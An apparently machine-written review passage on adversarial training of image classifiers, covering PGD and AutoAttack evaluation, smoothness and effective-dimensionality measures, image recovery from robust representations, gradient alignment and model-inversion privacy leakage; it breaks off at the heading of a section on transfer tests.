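# Why adversarially trained networks learn smoother representations, and whether effective dimensionality predicts their robustness

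## Adversarial training, features, and the several meanings of effective dimensionality

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In image classification the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, fits a network to the worst altered version of each training image within a fixed distance, rather than to the original image. The network therefore has to give the right answer everywhere within that distance of each training image.

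Adversarially trained networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones, and their internal features change more gradually as the image changes. Researchers can recover an approximate image from those features, which also often work well on new tasks. Why does training on worst-case perturbations make features smoother? And does a low "effective dimensionality", roughly a count of the directions that matter, predict which networks are robust? The second question is ambiguous because researchers have used the phrase for at least four different objects.

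### The training objective and its inner search

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for a correctly labelled image x as any valid image within a radius ε of x that the classifier labels differently. Most papers measure distance with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel value separately, so ε = 8/255 allows every colour channel of every pixel to move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

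Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over images x and labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximisation inside that average:

min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. If the inner loss is close to zero for an image, no allowed perturbation changes the label the network gives it.

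Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point within ε of the image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back into the allowed region:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y) )

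Here Π is the clipping step. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. They then updated the weights with the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner search finds a true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

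To check whether a better search could find much worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. At this radius, networks trained against a single large gradient step instead of PGD overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned to predict one class for every input, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

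### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Computing it exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This count gives an upper bound, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. Mądry and colleagues' wide residual network scored 87.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 50.0% under seven PGD steps at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

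For years this looseness let weak defences look strong. Croce and Hein traced part of the trouble to PGD's fixed step size and part to the cross-entropy loss that it usually maximises. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to step in. They showed this on one published model by dividing its output scores by a constant, which left its decisions unchanged but made PGD work again.

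Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a ratio of score differences that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the network without using gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but two models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

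*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack at fixed radii for each dataset. It excludes defences with zero gradients, random outputs, or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because these mainly obstruct attacks. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. For one model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, it found 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack thirty times lowered the figure to 7.4%. The leaderboard therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy found by any attack.

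As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, after training with 300 million additional synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% robust accuracy, and a standard network of similar type had 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, the best RobustBench entry had 42.66% robust accuracy.

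Robustness also reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 leaderboard models with published accuracies for ordinary networks. The last column below uses only the models for which there was a published accuracy for an ordinary network with the identical architecture.

| Dataset and radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy relative to the same architecture, in points |
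|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 |

These gaps probably understate how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because many of the robust models had extra training data. Since standard and robust networks also differ in accuracy, any third property that varies with accuracy can look like a cause of robustness when the two are compared.

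### Features, robust and non-robust

An image's representation is the vector of activations it produces in a specified layer, usually the one just before the final classifier. That layer is a natural choice because the classifier in most networks is linear. For each class, it adds up the activations with fixed weights, and it picks the class with the highest total.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use "feature" more broadly, for any function f that maps an image to a number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they define:

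- a useful feature, for which E( y · f(x) ) ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the label;
- a robustly useful feature, for which E( min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ) ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that the correlation survives the worst perturbation of every image;
- a useful, non-robust feature, which has the correlation on clean images and loses it under attack.

With a linear feature f(x) = w·x + b, for example, an adversary who may change each pixel by up to ε can lower y · f(x) by as much as ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. A feature with usefulness ρ has only ρ − ε‖w‖₁ left under attack. If it puts a small weight on each of thousands of pixels, ‖w‖₁ can be large, and a perturbation that is tiny at every pixel can reverse the feature's correlation with the label.

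Ordinary training does not discourage useful, non-robust features, since they lower the loss like any others. Ilyas and colleagues supported this view by showing experimentally that classifiers can learn from non-robust features alone. They also concede that their definition is looser than the intuition behind it, because adding a useless, fragile function to a robust feature can produce a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust.

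### What "smoother" means

The quantity ‖w‖₁ is also the simplest measure of smoothness, because it is the most that the linear feature can change per unit of ℓ∞ distance. For a deep network, this maximum rate varies from image to image, and there are several ways to measure it.

The most local measure uses the Jacobian, the matrix J(x) of derivatives of each output or activation with respect to each pixel. For a very small perturbation δ, the output changes by about J(x)δ. Studies summarize this matrix with different norms. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, reflects the response to a perturbation in a random direction, while the operator norm gives the response in the worst direction. A network can respond weakly to most random perturbations and still be very sensitive along one direction, which an attacker can exploit.

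Some studies instead report the gradient of the loss, which combines the Jacobian with the slope of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. That gradient can vanish just because the network is overconfident, as in the model that Croce and Hein rescaled, so a small loss gradient is weak evidence that the network is smooth. A plotted gradient can also look smooth because neighbouring pixels have similar values, but this kind of smoothness describes the gradient's pattern rather than its size.

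A local Lipschitz constant covers a whole neighbourhood instead of a single point. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, estimate it by searching around each test image xᵢ for the point x′ that maximises

‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖∞

and averaging the results. Since the search is a version of PGD, it can miss the true maximum and make a network look smoother than it is. On CIFAR-10, with radius 0.031 (about 8/255), they measured 425.71 for a standard network and 26.23 for an adversarially trained one.

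How well smoothness protects a decision depends on the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Suppose no class score can change by more than L per unit of distance within radius r. A perturbation of size r then lowers the correct score by at most Lr and raises any other by at most Lr, so the decision stands if the margin is greater than 2Lr. Halving all the scores halves both L and the margin without changing robustness. Yang and colleagues found that two networks with similar Lipschitz estimates can differ widely in robustness. A network trained with a penalty on its input gradients had an estimate of 28.53, almost as low as the adversarially trained network's, but its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 21.32%, compared with 43.51% for the adversarially trained network.

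A classifier can in principle be both smooth and accurate. Yang and colleagues proved that if images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier whose scores are based on distance to each class can be smooth, accurate and robust to perturbations of size up to r. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair of images with different labels is 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual attack radius. However, the proof does not guarantee that gradient training on a finite sample will find such a classifier.

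Croce and colleagues tracked smoothness through the layers by applying a similar estimate to the network up to any chosen layer, letting both points of the pair move within the neighbourhood. Among CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture, the standard network was the least smooth at every layer, but two of the most robust networks were the next least smooth in the middle layers. Those two used a different activation function, which may have inflated the scale of their activations. They therefore also computed an "angular" version, which divides each activation vector by its length before comparing. On this measure, all the robust networks had values of the same order of magnitude. Whether one network has smoother features than another therefore depends on the layer, the radius, and whether the measure removes overall scale.

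### Counting directions

Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial with examples from personality psychology, explains the general idea of effective dimensionality. The effective dimensionality of K correlated variables is the equivalent number of independent dimensions with equal variance. It ranges from 1 to K, and stronger correlations make it lower.

Calculating a layer's effective dimensionality starts with the covariance matrix of its activations over many images. Each entry measures how a pair of activations varies together after the mean of each is subtracted. The matrix's eigenvectors are uncorrelated directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. The eigenvalues, listed from largest to smallest, form the eigenspectrum. Three formulas turn the eigenspectrum into a single count of dimensions.

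The participation ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and D when it spreads equally over D directions.

The entropy-based effective rank converts the eigenvalues into shares pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ and takes

exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

It has the same extremes, but gives small eigenvalues more weight.

The third formula is

N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

where z is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. An eigenvalue far above z adds almost 1 to the sum and one far below z adds almost nothing. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, took this formula from David MacKay's work of the early 1990s on Bayesian neural networks, where z has a definite meaning. In Bayesian linear regression with noise of unit variance, suppose each weight starts with a prior variance of 1/z. Data with curvature λ along some direction reduce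 that variance to 1/(λ + z). The fraction removed is λ/(λ + z), so N_eff adds up, over all directions, how much of the initial uncertainty the data have eliminated.

Take a spectrum with just four eigenvalues: 10, 5, 1 and 0.1. Their sum is 16.1 and the sum of their squares is 126.01.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.06 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 2.37 |
| N_eff with z = 1 | 2.33 |
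| N_eff with z = 0.1 | 3.38 |

Much of the disagreement between these measures comes from the smallest eigenvalue. Deleting it lowers the participation ratio by about 0.03 and the entropy-based rank by about 0.08, but it lowers N_eff at z = 0.1 by exactly 0.5. The entropy-based rank also depends on which matrix is used. Some researchers compute it from the singular values of the centred activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, and this gives a rank of 3.15 for the same four directions.

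The measures also respond differently to scale. Multiplying every eigenvalue by ten raises N_eff at z = 1 from 2.33 to 3.38 but leaves the participation ratio and the entropy-based rank unchanged. If N_eff is measured at a fixed z, a training method that only shrinks all the eigenvalues by the same factor will therefore appear to reduce the dimension.

### Four objects with a dimension

The choice of formula matters less than the choice of object.

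| Object | Axes of the space | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of a layer | One per unit, often hundreds | Images vary the layer's activity along few directions |
| Hessian of the loss | One per weight, often millions | The data determine few combinations of weights |
| The data | One per pixel value, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 | Natural images occupy a thin part of pixel space |
| Inputs accepted as one class | One per pixel value | Few directions of change leave the network confident in that class |

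The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, so its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves when the weights move. Adversarial attacks perturb the image rather than the weights, so linking these eigenvalues to robustness needs an argument or evidence. Maddox and colleagues proposed the Hessian's N_eff as a guide to how well a network generalises, and *Complexity Matters* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2024) later proposed it as a measure of robustness. For large networks, researchers compute only the leading eigenvalues and treat the rest as negligible. Rescaling the weights in a way that preserves the network's function also changes N_eff, so Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parameterisation.

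For data, the usual quantity is the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to move along the set on which the data lie. It can differ in either direction from a count based on covariance. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each of them, but a participation ratio of 2. For the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 20 from the distances between nearest neighbours, and a participation ratio of about 10. The nearest-neighbour estimate tends to be too low unless the sample is enormous. Salvatore and colleagues also applied both measures to the last object in the table, which they call the "perceptual manifold". It consists of all the inputs that a network assigns to a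 class with high confidence, including ones that look like noise to a person.

These dimensions can be very different numbers even for a linear classifier. Suppose it computes one feature, w·x, from a CIFAR-10 image and labels the image "cat" whenever the result exceeds a threshold c. Its representation has one dimension, but the set of images it labels "cat" is a solid region of pixel space and so has 3,072. Its Hessian can have any rank up to the number of weights, depending on the training images. The smallest ℓ∞ change that moves an image across the boundary, ignoring the limits on pixel values, is |w·x − c| / ‖w‖₁. Two such classifiers can differ widely in that distance even though their representations both have one dimension and their sets of cat images both have 3,072. Neither of those two dimensions determines robustness by itself, so any connection between them and robustness has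 to come from how training shapes real networks.

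## Measurements inside trained networks: smoother gradients and recoverable images

Smoothness and recoverability are different properties. In a smooth network, images that differ slightly have similar representations. Recovering an image from its representation requires the converse, that images with similar representations look alike. A network that gave every image the same representation would be perfectly smooth, but no one could recover an image from it. Adversarially trained networks have a good deal of both properties, while ordinary networks have little of either.

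### Recovering an image from its representation

The main evidence on recoverability comes from Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They used two datasets: ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of those classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. Adversarial training used seven PGD steps within an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change at the full radius, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, moves each colour value by about 2 on a 0–255 scale.

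| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ℓ2 radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

The inversion procedure needs a source image x₁ and a target image x₂. Engstrom and colleagues computed the target's representation R(x₂), taken from the layer before the classifier. They then changed the source by gradient descent, for 10,000 steps, to minimise

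‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

In the ordinary network, the search produced an image that still looked like the source, even though its representation nearly matched the target's. In the robust network, the result had the target's main visible features, though not every detail, whether the search started from another photograph or from random noise.

A second experiment limited the length of δ. The ordinary network's representation came close to the target's while the image stayed near the source, but the robust network's came close only when the limit was far larger than the training radius of 3.0. Even under a tight limit, the altered images showed traces of the target.

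This experiment also measures smoothness. If the representation can change by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, and the source and target representations start a distance D apart, then δ must have length at least D/L to bring them together. The short δ that worked on the ordinary network therefore proves that its L is large. The evidence for the robust network is weaker, because a better search might have found a shorter δ. Still, adversarial training only penalizes wrong answers within a distance of 3.0 from each training image, and the robust network's representation resisted change well beyond that.

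Recovery also worked on images unlike the training data. Engstrom and colleagues inverted photographs from ImageNet classes outside the nine training categories, as well as structured random patterns. In both cases, the reconstructions resembled the originals. The robust network had therefore kept visual information that its classification task did not need.

They also blended two images by inverting a weighted average of their representations, λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂), for a series of values of λ. The resulting images changed plausibly from one to the other, whereas averaging the pixels superimposes the two images. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used the same property to build a measure of visual distance in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*. They defined the length of a small image change by how much it altered the activations in several layers of a robust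 network, then searched an image generator for the shortest path between two pictures. These paths gave smoother transitions than paths based on pixel distance or on an ordinary classifier's features.

The individual activations of a robust network are also easier to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues chose one activation at a time and altered an image to maximise it. With the ordinary network this usually produced meaningless patterns, which is why earlier researchers had added constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. The robust network produced recognisable features without such constraints, and the same activation gave the same kind of feature from different starting images. The test photographs that activated it most strongly also showed that feature. When they stopped altering a photograph early, the process had added stripes or red limbs and left the rest intact.

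Engstrom and colleagues judged these results by eye, except in the test with a limited δ. They did not score how closely the reconstructions resembled their targets, but they chose many of the examples at random, which reduces the risk that the figures show only the best cases.

### What "approximately invertible" means

ResNet-50 turns the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 photograph into 2,048 activations. No continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one can give every input a different output, so many images must share each representation, and the inversion finds one of them. "Approximately invertible" means that this image has the target's visible content, not that the network has a mathematical inverse.

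Some networks have an exact inverse because they are built from reversible layers, each with as many output values as input values. Engstrom and colleagues point out that blending two representations in such a network does not produce a sensible blend of the images. An exact inverse guarantees that no two images share a representation, but not that nearby representations correspond to similar images.

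### Does adversarial training discard information?

According to the information bottleneck, a theory of what makes a good representation, a network should keep what it needs to predict the label and drop the rest. For an image x, a label y and a representation z, training should minimise

−I(z; y) + β I(z; x)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the penalty for keeping detail. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, saw a conflict between this theory and the inversion results. Robust networks are less accurate, presumably because they use fewer of the features that predict the label. Why, then, can researchers recover so much of the image from their representations?

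Terzi and colleagues answer by distinguishing the information in the activations from the information the classifier effectively uses. Ordinary training updates the weights from small random batches, so the weights fluctuate. They model this fluctuation as Gaussian noise, which is largest for the combinations of weights that matter least to the loss. They define effective information as the information about the image that remains in the activations after this noise is added to the weights. A detail that the noise wipes out may still be present in the noise-free activations, where an inversion can find it, but the classifier could not have depended on it during training.

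For k activations, they approximate the effective information as

H(x) − E( ½ log( (2πe)ᵏ / |F| ) )

Here H(x) is the entropy of the images, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the noisy activations respond to changes in the image. A smaller determinant |F| means less effective information. Adversarial training limits the largest eigenvalue of this kind of matrix, because an attacker uses the most sensitive direction. But the determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues, and the others could grow while the largest shrinks, so the training objective alone does not guarantee a loss of information.

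Terzi and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence. In a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, the Fisher information of the weights fell as the training radius grew. In their formula, F depends on this quantity and on the Jacobian of the representation, so the measurement supports their account as long as the Jacobian does not grow to compensate. They also reconstructed "effective images" by matching representations computed with noisy weights, and these images had lost detail. Adding the noise only once, before an ordinary inversion, gave better reconstructions in about 200 steps instead of 8,000. They suggest that the noise helps the search escape poor local minima. If so, the speed-up is weak evidence of which information the classifier uses.

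Another, simpler explanation for the puzzle is that mutual information depends on the images that actually occur, while the inversion search can end at a doctored image. If every natural photograph had its own representation, the representation would identify the photograph completely, even if some doctored image shared it. An ordinary network could therefore retain all the information and still fail the inversion test. Engstrom and colleagues note that earlier researchers did reconstruct images from ordinary networks, by restricting the search to natural-looking images or by training a second network to do the reconstruction. Better inversions from a robust network are thus poor evidence that its activations hold more information. A fairer test would be to train the same reconstruction network on both kinds of representation and compare the errors.

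### Input gradients that resemble images

Smoothness alone does not explain why the inversions look like their targets. At each step, the search moves the image along

J(x)ᵀ( R(x₂) − R(x) )

where J is the Jacobian of the representation. This is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual activations. Smoothness limits the size of those gradients, but the result can only resemble a photograph if their pattern does too. Researchers call gradients with this property perceptually aligned.

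Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the property depends on adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of the image. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise, then altered photographs along the smoothed network's gradient to raise the score of a chosen class, staying within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the original. The images came to resemble the chosen class, while the same procedure on an ordinary network produced something like noise. More smoothing tended to produce one coherent object instead of scattered fragments. Images generated from random starting points often lacked overall coherence. In one, a solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes.

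Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the pattern by the directions in which a network is robust. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. A small change to an image then splits into a part along the surface, which leads to another plausible image, and a part that points off it. A network is off-manifold robust if its output responds much less to changes off the surface than to changes in general.

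For small noise, this is the same as having gradients that lie along the surface. Let f be one output of the network and u Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction. To first order, f(x + u) − f(x) = ∇f · u, and the average square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise is restricted to off-manifold directions, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes, and the average is σ²‖∇f_off‖². The ratio of the two,

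‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

is both the relative response to off-manifold noise and the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. The theorem therefore restates the pattern in the gradients as a kind of robustness. It does not show that robust training produces either.

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including a gradient penalty and training with noise, and increased the strength of each in steps. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to estimate the directions along the surface at each image. They then measured how the trained networks responded to random noise of a fixed size.

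Without robust training, the networks responded more to noise off the data manifold than to noise along it. As the strength of robust training increased, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, the on-manifold response also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. One likely reason is that the classification loss requires the output to change between real images of different classes, but nothing in the data requires it to change off the manifold.

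They also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients point towards more probable images. The visual similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Networks adversarially trained on ImageNet showed the same rise, and very strong training on a reduced-size version of ImageNet produced the decline. More smoothness is therefore not always better, because the most image-like gradients came from networks that had become smooth off the surface but not yet along it.

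These measurements are limited because the autoencoder only approximates the surface of natural images, and random noise does not test how a network responds to a change in the worst direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the relevant surface contains only the parts of an image that bear on its label, so the gradient should ignore an irrelevant background. They tested this on handwritten digits with an added letter "A" that carried no information about the digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the difference considerably.

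Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, made classifiers significantly more robust by training them directly to have perceptually aligned gradients. Better alignment gave more robustness, and adding the same objective to existing adversarial training methods improved them too. Because Ganz and colleagues changed the gradients themselves, their result is stronger evidence of a causal link than a comparison of networks that are already trained.

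### Recoverable faces as a privacy cost

If following a network's gradients produces recognisable images, an attacker may be able to use those gradients to reveal its training data. In a model inversion attack on a face-recognition network, the attacker has the network's weights but no photograph of the target person. They adjust the input of an image generator until the network confidently identifies the generated face as that person. Engstrom and colleagues, by contrast, inverted the representation of a particular image, which they already had.

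Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, ran model inversion attacks on networks with and without adversarial training. Researchers usually score these attacks by whether a separate classifier correctly identifies the reconstructed face. Smith and colleagues scored the same faces twice, once with an ordinary classifier and once with an adversarially trained one. The table shows their results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, a set of labelled face photographs.

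| Attacked network | Clean accuracy | Faces identified by the ordinary classifier | Faces identified by the robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial training | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial training, larger radius | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Adversarial training protects privacy by the usual score but makes the leak much worse by the other. Smith and colleagues treat neither classifier as definitive. A robust classifier may recognise visible facial structure that an ordinary one misses, but it may also favour faces from another robust network because the two rely on similar features. A third measure is the distance between the reconstructed face and the person's real photographs in the features of FaceNet, a separate face-recognition network. Under the strongest attack, this distance was 0.712 for the ordinary network, and 0.758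 and 0.829 for the two robust ones, so the ordinary network leaked the most by this measure. This result does not settle which score is right, and human judgements of the faces would help.

The broader relationship between robustness and leakage has more support. Smith and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts leakage from clean and robust accuracy, using an undefended network and three privacy defences, then tested it on other defences and training methods. In that test, the pseudo-R² was 0.598 with the standard attack and the ordinary classifier, and 0.740 with stronger attacks and the robust classifier, where 1 would be perfect. A score for how well the gradients aligned with the generator's images predicted leakage far less well, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085. Gradient alignment is a plausible mechanism, but this measure of it explains little of the difference in leakage between networks.

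### Convolution filters

Some researchers have looked for smoothness in the weights. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image. A filter whose neighbouring weights are similar averages nearby pixels, which suppresses high spatial frequencies, the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that robust networks rely mainly on low frequencies, while ordinary networks use high frequencies more.

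Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, plotted the first-layer filters of two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network's filters looked smoother. To test whether smooth filters cause robustness, they smoothed the filters of trained networks by adding to each weight a multiple ρ of its eight neighbours.

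| Network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, ℓ∞ radius 0.03 | Under PGD, ℓ∞ radius 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed with ρ = 1 | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed with ρ = 1 | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing the first-layer filters made the ordinary network slightly more robust but greatly reduced its clean accuracy. At radius 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the smoothed network was still far less robust than an adversarially trained one. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the method, since Wang and colleagues did not retrain the later layers to work with the altered filters. Even so, smooth first-layer filters account for only a small part of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

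A much larger comparison also casts doubt on the visual impression. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, collected 71 robust networks from RobustBench and compared their 3 × 3 filters with those of ordinary networks of the same architectures. In the first layer, almost all the robust networks had many filters that put their weight on a single position and added up the colour channels there. Such a filter passes all spatial frequencies equally, so it is not smooth in Wang and colleagues' sense. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters and the activation function that follows, which sets negative values to zero, together cut off small perturbations. Plots of the activations showed perturbations disappearing from parts of the image. In the deepest layers, the ordinary networks' filters resembled a blur, while the robust networks'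 filters were more varied.

They measured this variety with an entropy of the filters' covariance eigenvalues, which is essentially the logarithm of the effective rank defined earlier, computed from each filter's nine weights instead of a layer's activations. Across all the ordinary networks' filters, a single direction accounted for 67% of the variance. The robust networks' filters spread their variance more evenly, so their effective dimensionality was higher, contrary to the claim that low dimension goes with robustness. The difference shrank from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and was unclear on ImageNet. The comparison is also only observational, and some of the robust networks had extra training data that the ordinary ones lacked.

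### How far an attack moves the representation

The filters are too indirect a guide to the smoothness of the whole network. Attacking an image and measuring how its representation changes is more direct. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) did this at every layer in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two sets of activations for the same images and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the sets are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

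In ordinary networks, clean and attacked images had similar activations in the early layers, but the similarity fell almost to zero by the last layer. In robust networks it stayed high throughout. This pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and on two small subsets of ImageNet. The robust networks' layers were also more similar to one another, even when they were far apart, and a larger training radius increased this similarity. Yet attacks lowered the robust CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy from 87.6% to 44.2%. CKA can stay high while many predictions change because it summarises the overall arrangement of the images, and an image only has to cross the nearest decision boundary to be misclassified.

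In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) report a conflict between stable representations and robust accuracy. They trained 48 small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with no attack or with one of three single-step attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds ε · sign(g) to the image, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The other two attacks add g rescaled so that either its ℓ2 length or its largest entry equals ε. Ismalej and colleagues call the last the ℓ∞ attack.

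They tested each network on the attack it had trained on, and the ℓ∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. They then measured how far each of the three attacks moved the representations, relative to the typical distance between clean images. Averaged over the attacks, the ℓ∞-trained networks' representations moved the most of any defended networks' at the three larger values of ε.

The conflict comes mostly from the scoring. FGSM moves every pixel by ε, while the ℓ∞ attack moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full ε. At the second-largest ε, 16/255, the average ℓ2 length of the change was 1.33 for FGSM and 0.32 for the ℓ∞ attack, so the test was much easier for the ℓ∞-trained networks. The table gives the results at this level, where the ℓ2 attack used an ε of 1.0.

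| Training attack | Accuracy lost under own attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
| FGSM | 18.6 points | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| ℓ2 | 22.0 points | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 8.9 points | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |

When all the networks face the same attack, the ℓ∞-trained ones have the lowest accuracy of the three defended groups, which is consistent with their unstable representations. The same holds for every attack at the next level down and at the largest ε. Ismalej and colleagues point out that the tests were not equally difficult. They also found that no defended network's representations moved further than the undefended network's in any comparison.

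A smaller disagreement remains after this correction. Under FGSM at the largest ε, training on FGSM reduced the loss of accuracy from 85.6 points to 32.6, and the movement of the representation from 0.414 to 0.206. Training on the ℓ∞ attack achieved about a quarter of that improvement in accuracy but more than half of the improvement in stability. The networks were tiny, trained on 1,000 images and attacked only with single-step methods, and the distances come from a three-dimensional summary of the last hidden layer. Still, the gap is what we would expect from the margin argument, since a representation can become considerably more stable without becoming stable enough to keep most images on the right side of the boundary.

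## Transfer tests: how robust ImageNet models do on new tasks

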